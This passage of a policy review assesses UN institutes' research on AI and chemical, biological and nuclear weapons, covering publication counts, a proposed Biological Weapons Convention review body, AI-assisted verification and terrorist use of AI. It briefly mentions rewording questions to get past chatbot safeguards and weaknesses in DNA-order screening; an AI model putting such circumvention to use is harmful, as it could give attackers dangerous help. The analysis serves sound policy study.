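Judging by titles, UNIDIR's publications on AI focus on military use even more than its conferences do. Its specialists in AI and its specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons belong to different programmes, and for several years they wrote mostly about different things. They now work together mainly on the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties are negotiating over a standing body to review new science.

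### How UNIDIR divides the work

UNIDIR says its Security and Technology Programme studies emerging technologies, while its Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme tries to prevent the development, spread and use of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Either programme could study a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen.

In practice, UNIDIR's technology specialists handled its work on AI. UNIDIR (2024) told the General Assembly that in 2023 they launched an online portal on national AI policies, supported the first REAIM summit and held a conference on AI in warfare that drew more than 2,000 people. The weapons programme worked on other subjects that year, including a report for the Chemical Weapons Convention's review conference. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence* page still opens with how AI will change armies and wars. It lists escalation, malfunction and bias among the risks,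 but not the possibility that AI could help someone make a CBRN weapon.

The split between UNIDIR's programmes matters because AI specialists and weapons specialists tend to judge the same risk differently, as the UNODA and SIPRI dialogues showed. A paper from only one programme is likely to reflect that programme's bias.

UNIDIR has started to address the gap with its Science and Technology Watchtower, a cross-programme project that gives early warning of technical developments that could affect security. Most of UNIDIR's recent work on AI and biological weapons has come from the Watchtower, as events rather than papers.

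### How many publications deal with CBRN weapons

The table counts the publications dated 2023 or later that UNIDIR had filed under AI on its website by 22 April 2026. Each appears once, under the subject of its title. A title counts as military if it mentions the military, defence or autonomous weapons, and as CBRN if it mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or weapons of mass destruction.

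| Year | Military AI | CBRN weapons | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2026 (to 22 April) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 7 | 20 |

Twelve of the 20 titles (60 per cent) are military, compared with about a third of the session titles at the two Geneva conferences. The only CBRN title came from UNIDIR's project on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, not from either of the two main programmes.

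Titles are a crude measure of what a publication covers, and one of the "other" publications, a primer on large language models, discusses biological weapons. UNIDIR's filing also misses some papers. In November 2024, for example, the weapons programme contributed an article on AI and the bioweapons treaty to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. UNIDIR (2025) lists 20 items from the programme that year, and only this one has AI in its title. Including the primer and the article would raise the CBRN count to three out of 21.

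UNIDIR lists only one new publication with AI in its title from mid-July to mid-September 2026, and it is about quantum computing and AI in defence.

AI is also a fairly small part of what UNIDIR publishes. The institute counted 132 publications in each of 2024 and 2025, and it filed only 13 of the total under AI, or about one in 20. Research on AI and CBRN weapons together is therefore a very small part of its output, though UNIDIR publishes a good deal about these weapons without mentioning AI.

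### The 2023 classification of risks

In December 2022 Ioana Puscas, a researcher in the technology programme, began a project on confidence-building measures for AI. These are steps short of a treaty that make a state's behaviour easier for others to understand, such as giving notice of a missile test. Puscas planned to classify the risks first and then ask governments which measures they would accept.

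UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) came out of the project's first phase. Puscas thought that policy discussions lacked a full analysis of AI's risks and how they relate to each other. The project therefore began with risks in the technology and traced how they could become risks to peace and security.

If an early-warning system's software mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, for example, that is a technical fault that better testing might fix. It becomes an international risk if a government believes the warning and puts its forces on alert, and a rival sees the alert and does the same. Testing doesn't change how governments react to a warning, but a hotline between them might.

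The second phase ended with a report in July 2024. Puscas reviewed the theory and history of confidence-building measures in other fields, and UNIDIR held a workshop and ran surveys for national representatives. According to UNIDIR, the consultation revealed areas of agreement and shared concerns, which Puscas turned into a framework for thinking about future measures.

The two phases rest on different kinds of evidence. The classification is analysis, and its value depends on whether the categories are clear and complete. The consultation produced new information about what governments think. A survey of diplomats can show which measures states would tolerate, but not whether those measures would prevent a crisis.

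Confidence-building measures suit some CBRN risks much better than others. Nuclear-weapon states could tell one another which decisions they will never leave to a machine, and each would have a reason to listen. But terrorists who ask a chatbot about toxins won't disclose their plans, and governments have no direct line to them. Governments could still help each other reduce that risk, for instance by naming an office to call when one of them discovers that a widely available model gives dangerous answers.

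### The 2025 road map for military AI

UNIDIR's best-developed advice to governments is about their armed forces. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI that covered more than autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General asked states for their views. In March 2025 UNIDIR gave states a briefing note to help them reply.

In July the technology programme followed this with a longer report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace and Security* (2025). The staff tried to define what "the military domain" includes, then surveyed how armed forces use AI and what they gain from it. They also analysed the difficulties, considered recommendations and set out a ten-step road map towards governing military AI nationally and internationally.

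UNIDIR calls the road map "evidence-based" and says the report draws on UNIDIR's years of research. Much of that research consists of consultations. In 2024, for example, UNIDIR facilitated five regional meetings of governments and identified six points on which they converged and five on which they diverged. These consultations provide good evidence of what governments can agree on, which a road map needs, but little evidence of how AI systems behave.

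An earlier study in the same programme was more concrete. In 2023 Sarah Grand-Clément considered how far current and near-future AI could help with each of 18 military tasks. A similar study of a weapons programme would be useful for CBRN risks. An author could divide the making of a biological weapon into broad stages and judge whether AI removes an obstacle at each stage or only saves time. The study would have to stay general enough not to serve as instructions.

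The road map covers how states use AI in their own armed forces. It is relevant to nuclear weapons where those forces have them. Like UNIDIR's framework for industry, it was not designed for civilian AI.

### Language models and biological weapons

Puscas's *Large Language Models and International Security* (2024) comes closer to the risk that worries AI developers. Puscas wrote it as a primer for diplomats who may know little about the technology, and uses case studies to show that the same kind of model can be both useful and harmful. The defence cases include decision support, intelligence and wargaming, and the misuse cases include the spread of biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

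Puscas covers the limits of the models as well as their risks, and suggests actions to reduce the risks. This balance helps readers who might otherwise mistake every demonstration for a working weapon. But selected cases can show only that a kind of misuse is conceivable, not how likely it is or how much a model adds to what a person could find with a search engine.

The primer is also already dated. It was published in November 2024, before the two 2026 studies of how much AI helps novices in biology, one on a computer and one in a laboratory. It therefore lacks the best evidence available in late 2026 on both sides of the debate.

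### The Middle East study

The only AI publication with weapons of mass destruction in its title is Nasser bin Nasser's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Regional Security* (2025), which is about the proposed Middle East zone free of these weapons. States have discussed such a zone for decades without creating it. Bin Nasser considered what would happen if countries in the region began to compete in military AI, and concluded that an arms race could either increase or reduce the risk that weapons of mass destruction spread.

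A country that falls behind in AI-enabled drones and missiles might want a chemical or nuclear weapon to make up for it, while a country that pulls ahead might feel secure enough to do without one. Bin Nasser also thinks AI could make negotiations on the zone more urgent and might help with the technical side of arms control.

The study is based on scenarios, so it cannot show which outcome is more likely. Scenarios are useful if they help officials decide what to watch for, which here might be whether states that buy AI-enabled weapons become more or less willing to accept inspections.

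### Gaps on chemical weapons and nuclear command

No title in UNIDIR's list for 2024 pairs AI with chemical weapons or nuclear command. The same is true of the titles from February to August 2025 in its *Publications* and the titles it lists from November 2025 to May 2026.

At the start of 2024, UNIDIR (2024) announced that its research on reducing nuclear risks would "increasingly consider threats from converging technologies". In 2025 the weapons programme analysed how nuclear-armed states perceive risk, and in April 2026 it published a compendium of measures to reduce nuclear risk. It also planned tabletop exercises for 2026, in which people play through a crisis to see which measures help. These exercises could easily include AI, for example by giving one team a high-confidence warning from an AI system that the other team knows is unreliable.

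SIPRI has done more on this subject, including a full report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The report assesses AI in nuclear command and in conventional weapons, and its effect on second-strike forces, the weapons a country counts on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI helped an enemy find hidden submarines, a government might fear losing them and be tempted to fire first.

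UNIDIR may reasonably have left nuclear command to others, since a small institute that depends on voluntary contributions should not repeat SIPRI's work. The gap on chemical weapons is harder to justify. In its latest report to the General Assembly, UNIDIR describes the threat from chemical and biological weapons as the most perilous since the Cold War ended, partly because the technology is easier to obtain. UNIDIR also says that in 2025 it identified opportunities and challenges from new technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". Its main plan for chemical weapons in 2026 was an initiative to strengthen industry inspections. Drug-design models would fit well into that initiative, because inspectors already visit some of the companies that use them.

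### A science review body for the Biological Weapons Convention

UNIDIR has been more active on biological weapons. In June 2021 it published a study of how the Biological Weapons Convention could review science and technology. Its newer *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a joint effort with the convention's support unit, brings experts and diplomats together. An online session in November 2025, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges*, covered AI tools for designing molecules and organisms. Another in February 2026, *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, covered general-purpose models.

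In August 2026, alongside the ninth session of the convention's working group, UNIDIR and the support unit held a discussion on how to design the review body. According to UNIDIR (2026), the proposal has two parts, both of which would be only advisory. All parties could take part in an open-ended body, and a smaller reporting committee would do the detailed technical work.

For example, a university might release a protein-design model that can propose toxins unlike any on a control list. A government could then raise the model in the open-ended body, where delegates would decide whether it deserves attention ahead of other subjects. One question at the August meeting was how the body should choose its priorities.

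If the delegates take it up, the reporting committee gathers evidence. It could read the university's paper, ask protein chemists whether the designs would work in practice, and check how outside researchers have rated the tool. RAND, an American research organisation, presented one such rating at another UNIDIR event that week. Its Risk Index Observatory rates biological AI tools on a graded scale so that governments can spot the most dangerous ones early without restricting all of them.

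The committee then writes down what the model can do, what a user would still need and how sure its members are. Some members will probably disagree. Speakers from other advisory bodies said in August that a report can include dissenting views, and that this is often more useful than hiding them. For example, if an AI specialist and a virologist disagreed about a model, each could give reasons, and a diplomat would learn that the dispute was about laboratory skill rather than the model.

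Someone then has to make the report readable for diplomats. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have found from experience that advice has no effect until this is done, so the committee might add a two-page brief and answer questions in person. The report would go to the convention's existing cycle of meetings. States could respond by changing the national laws that the convention already requires them to have, by asking for a second report, or by doing nothing.

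The choice of members may matter more than the procedure. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which does similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, has 25 members who serve in a personal capacity for limited terms, so in principle they can contradict their governments. A committee of government representatives would find that harder, especially if an AI model came from one of their own countries.

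The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) had already simulated a body of this kind, using AI as the test case. Experts from several countries, including Argentina, Iran and the United States, discussed what AI could mean for biosecurity and for cooperation under the convention, and informally endorsed a report. This is encouraging because it shows that experts from countries with poor relations can agree on a text about AI. But they did not try to make recommendations, which is where governments usually start to disagree.

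### Weaknesses of the proposal

The review body could not require companies to hand over their test results. It would depend on what developers publish, and they publish little about weapons-related tests. An open-ended body would make this worse, because a company wary of telling UNODA how its safeguards failed would be even less likely to tell all the convention's parties. The small committee could perhaps receive summaries in confidence, but states not on it may object to advice they cannot check.

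A report on a particular model could also be out of date by the time delegates read it, because diplomats meet a few times a year and developers release new models every few months. The committee would do better to report on kinds of tool and on trends, such as whether novices are getting further in the laboratory than they did two years earlier. Such a report would stay current for longer and reveal less to someone looking for the most dangerous model.

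The political obstacles may be greater than the scientific ones. The working group moved from general debate to drafting text in 2025, but procedural deadlock prevented it from adopting a final report at the end of the year, according to SIPRI. A strictly advisory body should be easier to accept than inspections because it imposes no obligations, though that is also the main reason to doubt how much it would achieve. Still, governments without their own AI experts would gain an independent source of advice.

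### AI as an aid to verification

UNIDIR also studies how new technology could help to enforce the bans. The weapons programme has written several papers on verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Its plans for 2026 included developing a verification mechanism for present and future threats. AI is one of the tools under discussion.

At the second August event, UNIDIR and the support unit invited researchers to present what they had built. Two Hamburg universities are working on an early-stage project called VERIBIO. A factory that grows bacteria for a vaccine or an enzyme produces a recognisable pattern of measurements. The researchers use an AI model to detect deviations from the expected pattern, which could mean that someone has swapped the strain for one that makes a harmful agent. The method is also meant to protect the company's secrets.

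This could solve a real problem, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look alike and companies don't want inspectors to see everything. False alarms are the main obstacle. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 batches a year and one is a weapon. A model that catches 95 per cent of weapons batches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate ones would raise about 101 alarms, of which about one would be genuine. The inspectors would have to investigate every alarm, and each visit would expose some of the secrets the method was supposed to protect. The researchers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 10,000 to make an alarm as likely to be right as wrong.

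Measurements of bacteria also vary for ordinary reasons, such as a change of nutrient or a faulty sensor, so the model would need a lot of data from normal production, which companies may not want to share. The convention has no inspectors to follow up an alarm, so for now a company or a national regulator would have to use the method voluntarily.

VERTIC, a British organisation that works on treaty verification, and King's College London presented a method that could show where such monitoring would be most useful. The researchers mapped the steps in hypothetical biological weapons programmes, from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon, much as IAEA inspectors map the routes by which a country could obtain a nuclear weapon. They looked for signs an outsider could observe at each step, compared these with the yearly reports states already submit under the convention, and found practical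 gaps.

AI complicates such maps because a team that does more of its early work on a computer may order fewer materials and run fewer experiments, which leaves fewer signs to observe. The team still has to grow, process and deliver the agent, so monitoring would have to concentrate on these later steps. Orders for synthetic DNA can also be monitored. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, offers suppliers an open-source tool for checking orders against dangerous sequences. This check is most reliable for known threats. If a design tool proposes an unfamiliar protein that has the same effect as a known threat, an order for its DNA may pass a check that looks for similarity to listed sequences.

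SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) deals with related uses of AI, which could help officials with treaty reports and export controls. These uses are less ambitious than detecting a secret weapons programme, but they may be useful sooner. A small government could use a language model to draft its yearly report on laboratories, and an official could correct the mistakes before sending it. An error in such a report does much less harm than a false accusation against another country.

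### The evidence behind UNIDIR's claims

None of UNIDIR's main AI studies is based on an experiment with an AI model. Puscas used analysis, case studies and a consultation, bin Nasser used scenarios, and the technology programme built its road map on earlier research. Outside groups carried out and presented the technical work at the August events.

UNIDIR collects original data on other subjects. In 2025 it ran eight surveys, with more than 6,700 respondents, about why people join and leave armed groups. In 2023 its weapons programme published the results of a field experiment at Menzingen, Switzerland, on verifying that a site contains no nuclear weapons (listed in UNIDIR's *Publications*). It could do something similar for AI without handling dangerous material. For example, it could give diplomats a developer's public safety report and test whether they can tell how much the model would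 help a novice. If most could not, that would be a good reason to ask companies for clearer reports.

National AI institutes are better placed than UNIDIR to test models for weapons knowledge, but UNIDIR can use test results without running the tests itself. By 2026, it could draw on benchmarks, controlled trials and developers' published findings. In its summaries of the main studies, UNIDIR mentions workshops, surveys, case studies and scenarios, but no developer's test results.

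How much this weakens the work depends on the claim. Proposals for how a treaty body should choose its members, and advice on what governments might agree to, should rest on UNIDIR's knowledge of how such bodies work and do not need benchmark scores. But interviews with diplomats cannot settle whether language models make biological weapons easier to obtain, because that depends on what people can do with a model. UNIDIR could make its papers on that question much stronger by citing the trials, including those that found little effect, and by updating the papers when new trials appear.

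## The UNICRI and UN Counter-Terrorism Centre study of terrorist use of AI

UNIDIR mostly studies what governments might do with AI. UNICRI is a crime institute, so it starts with criminals and terrorists. It wrote its main study of terrorism and AI, *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), with the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), part of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. The study came out the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fewer than two of its 58 pages are about biological weapons, and no part is about chemical or nuclear ones.

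### How UNICRI and UNCCT made the study

Saudi Arabia funded the study, and one of the two drone attacks that UNICRI and UNCCT single out is the 2019 attack on Saudi Aramco's oil plants. That attack involved as many as 25 drones and would belong in any survey of the subject, whoever funded it. The study includes the usual disclaimer that its conclusions are not necessarily those of the Saudi government.

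The researchers worked mostly from published articles, official reports and news stories, and did no experiments with AI. On 9 February 2021 they held an online meeting at which experts reviewed their conclusions and suggested recommendations. Desk research is reasonable for a subject with so few real cases, but it tends to reflect the interests of earlier writers, and this study started from a report on cybercrime.

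That report was *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, by UNICRI, the cybersecurity company Trend Micro and the EU's police agency, Europol. UNICRI (2020) presented it as a guide for police and policymakers to the attacks that criminals were making with AI or might soon make. The examples include ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays), ways to fool image and voice recognition, and deepfakes, according to Digital Watch's *New report underlines malicious uses of artificial intelligence*. The three bodies also wanted police to use AI themselves and called for more research on defences, according to Riehle's (2021) *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*.

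### The 27 experts and their survey

The online meeting brought together 27 people from governments, companies, universities and international organisations. UNICRI and UNCCT name Europol, NATO, the Russian foreign ministry, the think tank Chatham House and the University of Cambridge among the participants. They also name the cybersecurity firms Link11, Malwarebytes and Trend Micro. The named participants include no frontier AI developer and no organisation that specialises in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

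The lack of a developer is a little surprising, because at least one frontier developer had already worked on the subject. OpenAI was one of the organisations behind the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI from which UNICRI and UNCCT took their classification of threats.

In a survey at the meeting, 12 of the 27 experts who responded (44 per cent) called the malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes "very likely", and the other 15 (56 per cent) called it "somewhat likely".

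The agreement means less than it seems to, because the published question gives no time frame and does not specify a type of use. It covers both an extremist who makes a poster with an image generator and one who designs a virus with AI. Anyone who expected terrorists to use AI in any way at any time had to answer that it was likely. The result therefore does not measure how worried the group was about CBRN weapons.

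One reason was that the experts thought AI was becoming easy enough for people with little money or training to use, and would let attackers do more at once. They also pointed out that terrorists need to succeed only once, that even a failed attack can spread fear, and that society increasingly depends on data and connected systems, including those in hospitals and in biological and nuclear facilities.

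### Sixteen malicious uses, one of them biological

The longest chapter describes 16 ways terrorists might use AI. UNICRI and UNCCT wrote it to stimulate thought, and they warn readers not to treat the list as a forecast.

| Purpose | Uses described | Number | About CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Overloading websites, malware, ransomware, guessing passwords, passing tests meant to block bots, encryption and decryption | 6 | 0 |
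| Physical attacks | Driverless vehicles, drones with facial recognition, genetically targeted biological weapons | 3 | 1 |
| Fundraising | Faked voices, cryptocurrency trading | 2 | 0 |
| Propaganda | Deepfakes and other manipulated content | 1 | 0 |
| Other tactics | Surveillance, fake online identities, passports with merged photographs, manipulating people online | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | 1 |

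The biological entry covers pathogens that would harm one ethnic group more than others. UNICRI and UNCCT feared that someone could combine machine learning with the genetic data that researchers share widely and with little regulation. But they treated the weapon as theoretical. Even biotechnology researchers did not know how to target a group this way, and anyone who tried would need advanced skills and specialised equipment.

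The study mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons only in passing. Some terrorist groups have shown an interest in acquiring chemical, biological or radiological materials. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier made plans for remote-controlled aircraft but did not carry them out. The study does not follow either point with an analysis of how AI might help such a group.

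UNICRI and UNCCT chose a very exotic example, a weapon aimed at one ethnic group, and did not discuss a novice who gets help with a known pathogen or a trained chemist who misuses a drug-design model. The study's timing partly explains this. Urbina and colleagues did not publish their experiment with toxic molecules until 2022, and GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in early 2021, appears in the study only as a tool for writing propaganda and fake news. Even so, a policymaker who read the study in 2021 could easily have concluded that AI would not matter to biological weapons for a long time.

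### Whether terrorists had the will and the means

UNICRI and UNCCT judged how serious the danger was using a common test, under which a threat requires both intention and capability. A group that wants a weapon but cannot make one poses little threat, and neither does a university laboratory that could make one but doesn't want to.

Terrorists rarely explain their plans, so UNICRI and UNCCT asked whether AI would appeal to them. The two bodies used criteria from Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, who thinks violent groups look for weapons that are cheap, simple, effective, and easy to get, carry and hide. AI met these criteria poorly in 2021. It took time, money and expertise to set up, and it often failed. By one estimate, 87 per cent of data science projects never went into use. Guns and explosives, by contrast, have worked reliably for terrorists for more than a century.

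Cronin also thinks these groups like technology that has many uses, works well with other tools and has symbolic power, and AI fits these criteria much better. There were also some signs that terrorists were interested in AI. Islamic State had tested a remote-controlled car with mannequins inside in 2016, and one of its supporters shared a video about facial recognition in March 2020. But UNICRI and UNCCT found no clear evidence that any terrorist organisation had used AI directly to improve an attack. People flew the armed drones that Islamic State had used since about 2016.

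UNICRI and UNCCT pointed out that anyone could download free software for building simple AI systems, but few terrorists seemed able to do much with it. Islamic State's hackers mostly ran programs that other people had written, without really understanding them. A group without the skills to build a system could perhaps buy the capability instead. In November 2020 an activist reportedly paid about $200 for a record of her own movements from Moscow's facial recognition system. Islamic State had also begun using drones successfully less than a year after first taking an interest in them.

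UNICRI and UNCCT concluded that terrorists' technical capability "may be considered low" and that AI-enabled terrorism was not a developed threat. They still advised governments to err on the side of caution, because the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had found that officials failed to imagine what terrorists might do.

That is good advice when a precaution costs little, but it doesn't help a government choose between precautions, because people can imagine almost any attack. UNICRI and UNCCT were aware of the problem and cited a warning from the researcher Renske van der Veer that consultants who sell protection can gain from alarm. The three cybersecurity firms at the meeting sold such protection, although nothing in the published results suggests that they raised the scores.

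The test would also have been more useful if UNICRI and UNCCT had applied it to each of the 16 uses instead of to AI as a whole. Many groups would like better forged passports, but few would want to start an epidemic that might kill their own supporters. Capability varies just as much, since a person can fake a voice with a phone but needs a laboratory to grow a pathogen. A single rating of "low" hides these differences and doesn't show whether AI would help most with the most dangerous uses.

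### Using AI and attacking it

UNICRI and UNCCT distinguish between the use and the abuse of AI. Terrorists use AI when it helps them carry out an attack, for example by steering a drone. They abuse it when they attack or trick an AI system that other people rely on.

The examples of abuse were all real, though none involved terrorists. Hackers altered a speed limit sign with tape, and two Tesla cars accelerated towards 85 miles per hour instead of 35. A German artist walked through Berlin with 99 phones and made Google Maps show a traffic jam that did not exist. In 2016 internet users fed Microsoft's chatbot Tay so much abuse that it began to post racist messages, and the company shut it down.

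UNICRI and UNCCT thought terrorists were probably more able to abuse AI, by deceiving someone else's system, than to use it themselves. This was one of their better judgements, because confusing an AI system in 2021 took far less skill than building one. The same reasoning applies to laboratories and chemical plants that hold dangerous materials. If one of them uses an AI system to watch for leaks or intruders, someone who can deceive the system may not need any AI of their own.

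Chatbots have since blurred the distinction between attacking an AI system and using one. A person who rewords a question about a toxin until the safeguards fail is attacking the model in order to use it. Developers look for this weakness when they red-team a model, but the 2021 study covers attacks and uses under separate headings. Someone following its scheme might check whether outsiders could break a chatbot and whether terrorists would want to use one, but not whether terrorists could break one to get dangerous information.

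### Three fictional attacks

UNICRI and UNCCT wrote three stories, set mostly in invented countries, to show readers what AI-enabled terrorism might look like. The experts then rated each one from 0 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

| Story | What AI does | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers secretly ruin a country's pandemic vaccine and discredit its prime minister | Helps them break into a hospital's network and fakes the prime minister's voice | 3.1 |
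| Five drones kill a public critic of a terrorist group | Recognises the victim's face | 2.8 |
| Extremists plan a series of bombings in a foreign capital | Merges photographs so that group members can travel on forged passports | 3.8 |

The experts gave their highest rating to the story in which AI does the least, only helping bombers with ordinary bombs cross a border. They gave their lowest rating to the story closest to science fiction, in which drones find their own victim. These ratings fit the view that terrorists prefer proven weapons and will use AI first for routine jobs.

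Small differences between the ratings mean little, because UNICRI and UNCCT published only the averages, not the number of answers or how much the experts disagreed. If all 27 experts answered, the vaccine story scored about eight points more in total than the drone story, so the two could have tied if eight experts had each changed their answer by one point. The gap between the passports and the drones is more reliable, at about 27 points on the same basis.

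The rating for the vaccine story also looks too high. The hackers' plan has at least five steps and fails if any one of them fails. Even if each step had an 80 per cent chance of working, the plan would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). People often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true in full. The same caution applies to stories about AI and biological weapons, because the attacker usually has to design, make, test and release something without a serious mistake.

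Nobody in the three stories uses a CBRN weapon. The vaccine story comes closest, since people die of an infectious disease, but the terrorists neither make nor spread the virus. The story shows that a group with no skill in biology could add to the deaths in an epidemic by attacking the health system's computers.

### The recommendations

The recommendations came from experts' comments at the February meeting. UNICRI and UNCCT sorted them into six groups: research, cooperation, awareness, training, policy, and the use of AI against terrorism. The only recommendation that clearly bears on biological weapons is to study further how AI combines with other technologies, including biotechnology, brain-computer interfaces and data manipulation.

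Several of the other proposals would be useful for CBRN risks, even though the experts had different dangers in mind. They wanted terrorists' adoption of AI to be monitored and governments to work closely with AI researchers. They also thought researchers, such as students and grant applicants, should hear about misuse from the earliest stages of development. UNODA and SIPRI later built a project on much the same idea. The grant application stage is an especially good time to discuss misuse because the work has not started and the funder can still ask for changes.

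The experts also suggested exploring regulation and certification to secure AI systems against hostile use and make someone accountable for misuse. This goes further than the voluntary measures UNODA offers. But UNICRI and UNCCT did not say who should certify a system or what it would have to withstand. Certifying a driverless car would require very different tests from certifying a protein-design model.

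UNICRI and UNCCT also propose promoting caution "while avoiding over-hyping the level of threat", and they mostly follow this advice themselves. They say they found no clear evidence of direct use of AI by terrorists, and they note that better AI would also help defenders. The dramatic stories and the ethnic weapon undercut this restraint, since a journalist or minister in a hurry is more likely to remember those than the word "low".

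Most of the recommendations don't specify who should carry them out, and none has a deadline. None of them calls for AI developers to test models for dangerous knowledge before releasing them. Such a recommendation would have been unusual in 2021, before any frontier developer had published a safety framework, but its absence is the biggest gap for readers concerned with CBRN weapons.

UNICRI and UNCCT's Japan-funded companion report, *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), introduces police and counter-terrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia to the use of AI against terrorism. It covers six uses: predicting terrorist activity, spotting signs of radicalisation, detecting false information, removing content, answering extremist messages and sorting large amounts of data. Much of it is about the drawbacks, such as threats to privacy, biased data and innocent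 people being wrongly flagged. All six uses concern what people do online, and CBRN weapons are not one of its subjects.

### What terrorists had done with AI by 2026

The judgement that no terrorist organisation had clearly used AI is now out of date. In August 2025 the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw described a video from Islamic State's Afghan branch in which an AI-generated newsreader spoke Pashto. Supporters had also used AI to make cartoon characters such as SpongeBob SquarePants sing the group's chants. Some of these clips had hundreds of thousands of views before platforms removed them.

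The 2021 study had foreseen these uses of AI for propaganda. Most of the other evidence is similar. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that several groups had experimented with generative AI, mainly to improve what they were already doing, and had adopted it fairly slowly. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center, a security research group, told Rudaw that Islamic State's use of AI was still at an early stage and not yet much cause for concern. Broekaert and Clarke caution against assuming that a new technology will transform terrorism just because it makes new tactics possible.

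The best comparison over time comes from the team of experts that monitors UN sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida. UNICRI and UNCCT had quoted its finding that neither group had made significant progress with technology in late 2020. In a report attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), the same team wrote that terrorists had become more proficient with AI, primarily in propaganda, and better at blending AI tools and visual effects into radicalisation and recruitment. But the team added that this "did not represent a step change in capability".

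Other UN officials have sounded more alarmed. In June 2026 Guterres said that new tools had "supercharged" terrorists' ability to recruit, raise money and plan attacks, according to IANS's *AI, digital platforms super-charging terrorist capabilities* (2026). He was talking about AI, digital platforms and unmanned weapons together, so his remark does not really contradict the monitoring team. In September the staff of the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee warned of an "acceleration gap" in which terrorists change their propaganda faster than governments change their laws, according to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026). They listed AI as one of several trends, along with the use of gaming platforms and violent footage.

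In 2021, UNICRI and UNCCT rated terrorists' capability "low", largely because of the skill a group would need to build or adapt an AI system. Chatbots have made most of that skill unnecessary, and a person who can't write code can now put a technical question to a very capable model. By the 2021 standard, terrorists' capability is no longer low. AI has also become much more attractive on Cronin's criteria, since it is cheap, simple and easy to get.

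Terrorists have nonetheless been slow to adopt AI, which suggests that difficulty of use was not the only thing holding them back. The Council of Europe's *CDCT publishes a report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology* (2025) describes a wider set of influences, including a group's strategy, structure, resources and relationships, and pressure from the authorities. Fear of exposure is probably one of them. Kozlowskyj's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (2025) reports that Islamic State worries about anonymity when it uses generative AI. The worry is reasonable, because a company that runs a chatbot can see what its users ask and may report them.

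Someone planning a chemical or biological attack would have even more to hide than a propagandist, and so has a good reason to avoid the best-known chatbots and download an open-weight model, which no company can monitor. Monitoring by developers may therefore deter careless attackers more than careful ones.

None of the terrorist uses described in these sources involves a CBRN weapon. That is somewhat reassuring and fits the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage on the hardest tasks. But public evidence will always make propaganda look like the main use, because terrorists want people to see propaganda and try to hide their plans for attacks. A failed attempt to get help with a toxin might leave no trace except in a developer's records.

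The 2021 recommendation to track how terrorists adopt AI is therefore hard to carry out without the companies. Later work on terrorism has involved them more. For an April 2025 paper, GIFCT, a forum that technology companies set up to counter terrorism online, discussed cases of misuse with 40 researchers, practitioners, company representatives and UN participants. It also held separate talks with companies that offer generative AI to the public (GIFCT, 2025). UNICRI and UNCCT would learn far more from a similar meeting than from another desk study, particularly if they asked the companies how often users seek help with chemical or biological weapons and what happens when they do.

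## UNICRI's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risk

UNICRI's AI staff worked on the 2021 terrorism study, while other staff deal with CBRN weapons full time. They help governments train officials, plan for emergencies and prosecute offenders, mostly in countries without a large AI developer. AI comes up occasionally in this work, usually in a list of new technologies.

### The Centres of Excellence

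Most of UNICRI's work in this area goes into the EU CBRN Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence, which the European Union funds and UNICRI helps run. The Centres are a network of governments, not laboratories. The network has 63 partner countries in Africa, Eastern Europe, Central Asia, the Middle East, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to UNICRI's *No Country Can Fight This Alone* (2026). The countries belong to eight regions and take part voluntarily (PreventionWeb, *15 years of international cooperation*).

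Each country appoints an official, called a national focal point, who leads a team from several ministries. A suspicious powder at an airport, for example, may concern the police, the health ministry, customs and the operator of the only laboratory that can identify it. The team starts with a needs assessment, using a questionnaire to find gaps in the country's laws, equipment and training. It then writes an action plan that sets out which gaps to close first. A regional secretariat helps to find the expertise. Neighbouring countries can draw up a joint plan.

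In UNICRI's *The past, the present and the future are in our hands* (2021), Antonia Marie De Meo, then its director, recalled that sceptics had doubted countries would commit to this work without a binding agreement. De Meo thought the pandemic had proved them wrong. In Central Asia the Centres bought protective equipment for front-line officers, and in Africa more than 1,500 people benefited from a campaign that included door-to-door visits, masks and training in safe burial.

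These examples show that countries used the network in an emergency, when they had strong reasons to. They are weaker evidence that a government will spend its own money on securing dangerous chemicals when there is no emergency. Still, most countries have stayed in the network, which had 62 members in 2021 and 64 in 2024.

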